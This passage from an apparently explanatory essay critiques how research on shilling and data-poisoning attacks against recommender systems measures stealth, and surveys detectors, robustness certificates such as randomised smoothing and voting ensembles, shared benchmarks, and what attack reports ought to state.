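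The older attack also reached 0.31% here, although it had reached nobody in an earlier test with the same data, recommender, number of fake accounts and method of choosing users. IndirectAD's result rose too, from 0.40% to 0.74%. These results cast doubt on the claim that the older attack fails completely at this budget.

These AUCs are too imprecise to rank the variants reliably. With ten fakes, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so another ten fakes could easily have given 0.63 or 0.81. The 50% and 30% versions have the same AUC with five fakes, probably because both percentages round to two profiles.

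An AUC also summarises the detector's performance across every false positive rate, including rates too high for any service to use. If the scores of fake and genuine users both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 would catch about 7% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Because fake accounts are so rare, nearly all the accounts it flagged would be genuine.

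But a detector that looks for pairs whose count has suddenly risen would probably do better. The average user in the book data has about eight books, which make 28 pairs, so in a fake profile of that length the suspicious pair counts for only 1/28 of the averaged score. If two books have 20 readers each among 21,965 users, and readers choose them independently, we would expect 0.02 people to have read both, so ten new accounts with that pair would be very conspicuous. A new sequel could cause a similar jump, so someone would still have to check. Mao and colleagues suggest watching for such changes, especially for unpopular items, but they tested only the averaged score.

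### A setting for stealth in DLDA

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, built an attack, DLDA, with a setting that is meant to control the balance between effect and stealth. DLDA uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. The samples are embeddings of fake users, and DLDA then converts each one into a set of whole clicks. To stop the fakes from forming a tight cluster, Qiao and colleagues add a dispersion loss to the training:

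L_disp = log of the average of exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²/τ) over all pairs of fakes.

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the model's internal representations of two fakes, and τ sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. The loss is 0 if all the fakes coincide and −2 if every pair is a squared distance of 2τ apart, so minimising it pushes the fakes apart. The setting is the weight of this loss relative to the ordinary one.

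Qiao and colleagues varied the weight up to 2, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, and measured the hit ratio, which is how often unpopular target items reached the top 50. On the smallest MovieLens dataset, the hit ratio rose to 2.21% at a weight of 1 and fell to 2.10% at a weight of 2. It also peaked at 1 on MovieLens 1M, but at 0.2 on the sparser Douban data. They call this the trade-off between success and stealth, but the other quantity they tracked, the change in overall recommendation quality, doesn't measure detection.

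They calculated several detection scores, but only for the smallest MovieLens dataset and only to compare results with and without the dispersion loss. The table shows some of these scores, together with AUSH and CLeaR, an earlier attack that has full access to the recommender.

| | Real users | DLDA | DLDA without dispersion | AUSH | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre of the real users | 1.63 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
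| Variance of that distance | 0.345 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.847 |
| Suspicion score from a graph-based detector | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Uncertainty of a classifier trained to separate fake from real | – | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Qiao and colleagues count fakes closer to the centre as stealthier. By that standard AUSH is the best of the four, and the dispersion loss makes DLDA slightly worse. But real users are on average further from the centre than DLDA's fakes, and their distances vary 12 times as much. If stealth means resembling real users, the dispersion loss helps a little, and CLeaR's average distance is the closest to the real average. The graph-based detector gives genuine users higher suspicion scores than the fakes, as FAP did with IndirectAD.

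A single account at a distance of 1.13 would look ordinary. The dataset has 942 users, so there were nine fakes, and if real distances roughly followed a normal distribution, nine randomly chosen real users would average 1.13 or less under 1% of the time. Testing the fakes as a group might therefore reveal them because they are too typical.

The classifier's uncertainty is the closest measure of what a service would want to know, because the classifier is trained on real and fake users together. Higher uncertainty means the two groups are harder to separate, and CLeaR scored higher than DLDA. Together, the scores show that DLDA's fakes aren't outliers. They don't measure what share of the fakes a service would catch at a given false positive rate, or how that share changes with the dispersion weight.

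### Evidence from a single user

Zhang and colleagues base their claim of stealth on one MovieLens user. Their attack and an older one each edit this user's history, and both edited versions repeat titles. They also argue that their edit respects the user's preference for films of the 1990s. Ten of the eleven entries in their version come from that decade, compared with five of eleven in the older attack's. But the user's own history includes films from 1949, 1956, 1974 and 1975, so an older film would not look out of place.

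An example like this can show how an attack chooses items and reveal a flaw, such as the repeated titles, but it can't show how often an attack escapes notice. Even if a detector had examined this one edit and missed it, the detection rate could still be as high as 95%, because a detector that good misses one edit in 20. Zhang and colleagues chose the user, whom they describe as representative, and judged the stealth of both edits themselves. They claim in their abstract a better evasion rate than earlier methods but report no rate from any detector.

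A stronger version of this test would use a few hundred randomly chosen users and have judges rate the histories without knowing which were edited. The judges would also need to see unedited histories, as in the study of VirusCascade's descriptions, because they will find some of those odd too.

### Guarantees for every change within a count

All these tests use particular attacks, so a model that passes may still fail against a better attack. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every change within a stated limit. In the earlier example with the films P, Q, R and S, film T's score had to rise by 0.6 before T appeared in the recommendations, and adding the most effective single film raised it by only 0.50. Since we checked every film the intruder could add, we have a certificate for one added film. Adding P and Q raises the score by 0.95, so there is no certificate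 for two.

This calculation is easy because the effects add up. In *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020) studied certificates for factorisation machines, where the effects are not additive. A factorisation machine scores a combination of features, such as the user, the item and the films the user has watched. Each feature has a weight, and each pair of features adds a further amount that depends on their embeddings.

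One general way to handle such pairs is to calculate an upper limit on their effect. Suppose no added film can raise T's score by more than 0.25 on its own, and no pair can contribute more than another 0.05. Two films then raise the score by at most 0.55, and T stays out of the list whichever two the intruder picks. If the limit were 0.65, we could not guarantee that T stays out, but a successful attack might not exist either, because the true maximum could be lower.

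For more complicated models, researchers can use randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common output. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) uses it to certify any graph neural network against changes to both edges and node features. In a simplified version, a service makes many copies of Ana's history, deletes each film from each copy with a probability of 60%, and runs the model on every copy to find its top film. The top film is film C in 95% of the copies.

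If an attacker adds one film, it disappears from 60% of the copies, and film C is still the answer for 95% of those. Even if C is the answer for none of the other copies, it keeps 57% of the total and remains the most common answer. If the attacker adds two films, both disappear from only 36% of the copies. Film C's share could then fall to about 34%, so it is no longer guaranteed to be the most common answer.

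The type of noise matters for sparse data. If the service changed each cell of an average MovieLens click profile with 1% probability, it would remove about two films and add about 35. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use different probabilities for additions and deletions.

Guarantees against fake users commonly rely on a vote between several models. Suppose a service divides its users into 100 groups at random and trains one recommender on each group. Every recommender suggests three films for Ana, and her final list contains the three films with the most votes:

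| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 92 | 81 | 55 | 40 | 12 |

The other 20 votes go to films with fewer than 12 each. Each fake user joins only one group, so it can corrupt only one recommender. At worst, that recommender takes one vote away from each of A, B and C and gives one each to D and E. After seven fakes, C still has at least 48 votes and D has at most 47, so all three films stay on the list. With eight fakes, D can replace C. To replace two of the three films, the attacker must also move E above B, which takes 35 fakes.

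In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee of this form for a method that works with any existing recommender. At least r of the N items that a user would see without an attack remain in the user's list, where r depends on the number of fake users. For classifiers, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Run-off Election* that a simple majority vote ignores how strongly each model prefers its answer, and they add a second round of voting that uses this information.

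A certificate doesn't require a definition of stealth because it covers every fake profile, including one that gives five stars to every film. But it has three drawbacks.

- The guarantee may not match the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues designed PORE against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse in general. A publisher who promotes a book needs only one place in each list. If r is 9 out of 10, the book could appear in every user's list without breaking the guarantee.
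- The protection can reduce accuracy. If a service splits the 6,040 MovieLens users into 100 groups, each recommender learns from about 60 people. The protected system also ignores small numbers of genuine new users.
- The limit on the number of fakes may be unrealistic. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that defences may tolerate only a small amount of false data, for example 0.1% of the dataset, and that in practice there is often no known limit on the amount. An attacker can post more data or pretend to be several users.

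The usefulness of a certificate against seven fake accounts depends on how much an eighth would cost the attacker, rather than on whether the accounts would be noticed. A service that requires a payment card for each account could estimate that cost, but a researcher with a public dataset usually can't.

### Shared benchmarks and tests on live platforms

Attacks would be easier to compare if researchers used the same set-up. Wang (2023), in *RecAD*, says the lack of a widely recognised benchmark for attacks and defences on recommenders leads to unfair comparisons and makes experiments less credible. The RecAD library is a first step towards such a benchmark. It collects datasets, code, settings and results, and records the attacker's knowledge and budget.

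The problem persists in later papers. Mao and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all use MovieLens 1M, but their filtered versions contain 3,416, 3,533 and 3,232 films respectively. Mao and colleagues keep 797,275 interactions, while Qiao and colleagues keep 575,281. One of these two papers measures hits in the top 20 and the other in the top 50, so their hit ratios would not be comparable even for the same attack.

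A benchmark could fix the data, target items, list length and budgets. Fixing the detectors is riskier, because researchers could then adjust their attacks to pass them, and passing would gradually become weaker evidence that an attack is unnoticeable. It would be better to add new detectors regularly and test old attacks against them.

There is little evidence from live platforms. Mao and colleagues cite two studies. Xing and colleagues (2013) attacked YouTube, Google and Amazon by forging requests that registered false clicks, and Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) attacked websites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. These services have probably changed considerably since then.

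A live test includes defences that no public dataset can reproduce. Mao and colleagues say their experiments leave out obstacles such as the cost of creating accounts, checks on the timing of interactions, bot detection and graph-based fraud detection. But an outside researcher who sees the recommendations change doesn't know whether the service flagged the accounts or would have removed them a week later. Real customers may also receive the manipulated recommendations. The services themselves could avoid both problems by adding simulated accounts, with times and device data, to a copy of their records and running their usual detectors on it.

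### What a report on an attack should state

Until there is a shared benchmark, readers can compare attacks only if each report describes its conditions in enough detail:

- The observer: who or what might notice the attack, and which data they have.
- The budget: the number of fake accounts and the number of interactions in each, as absolute numbers as well as shares. For edits to real users' histories, it should give the number of accounts affected and of changes to each. A reason why a real attacker would face this limit should accompany it.
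- The attacker's knowledge: the data, the model and any access to its recommendations. Xie and colleagues give the attacker all the real interactions, Mao and colleagues half of the data, and Qiao and colleagues a random quarter. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper has no access to the training data but uses "historical logs" to find items that occur together, so it isn't clear what this attacker knows.
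- The detectors: their settings, false positive rates and results against a cruder attack. At least one detector should come from somebody who knows exactly how the attack works and designed it afterwards, and at least one should examine the fake accounts as a group.
- The whole curve of effect against detection: the hit ratio at several levels of detection, not only at the attack's strongest setting. The curve needs the hit ratio without an attack, the list length, the number of candidate items and the variation between runs.

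The curve matters because two attacks can rank differently at different points along it. Here are invented results for two attacks with the same budget and knowledge. Each column shows the highest hit ratio an attack reached while the best detector, at a false positive rate of 1%, caught at most the stated share of its fakes.

| | 5% of fakes caught | 20% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
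| Attack Y | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

If a report gave only each attack's strongest result, X would rank first, with twice the hit ratio of Y. But against a service that investigates once it catches more than one in 20 fakes, Y would reach twice as many users as X.
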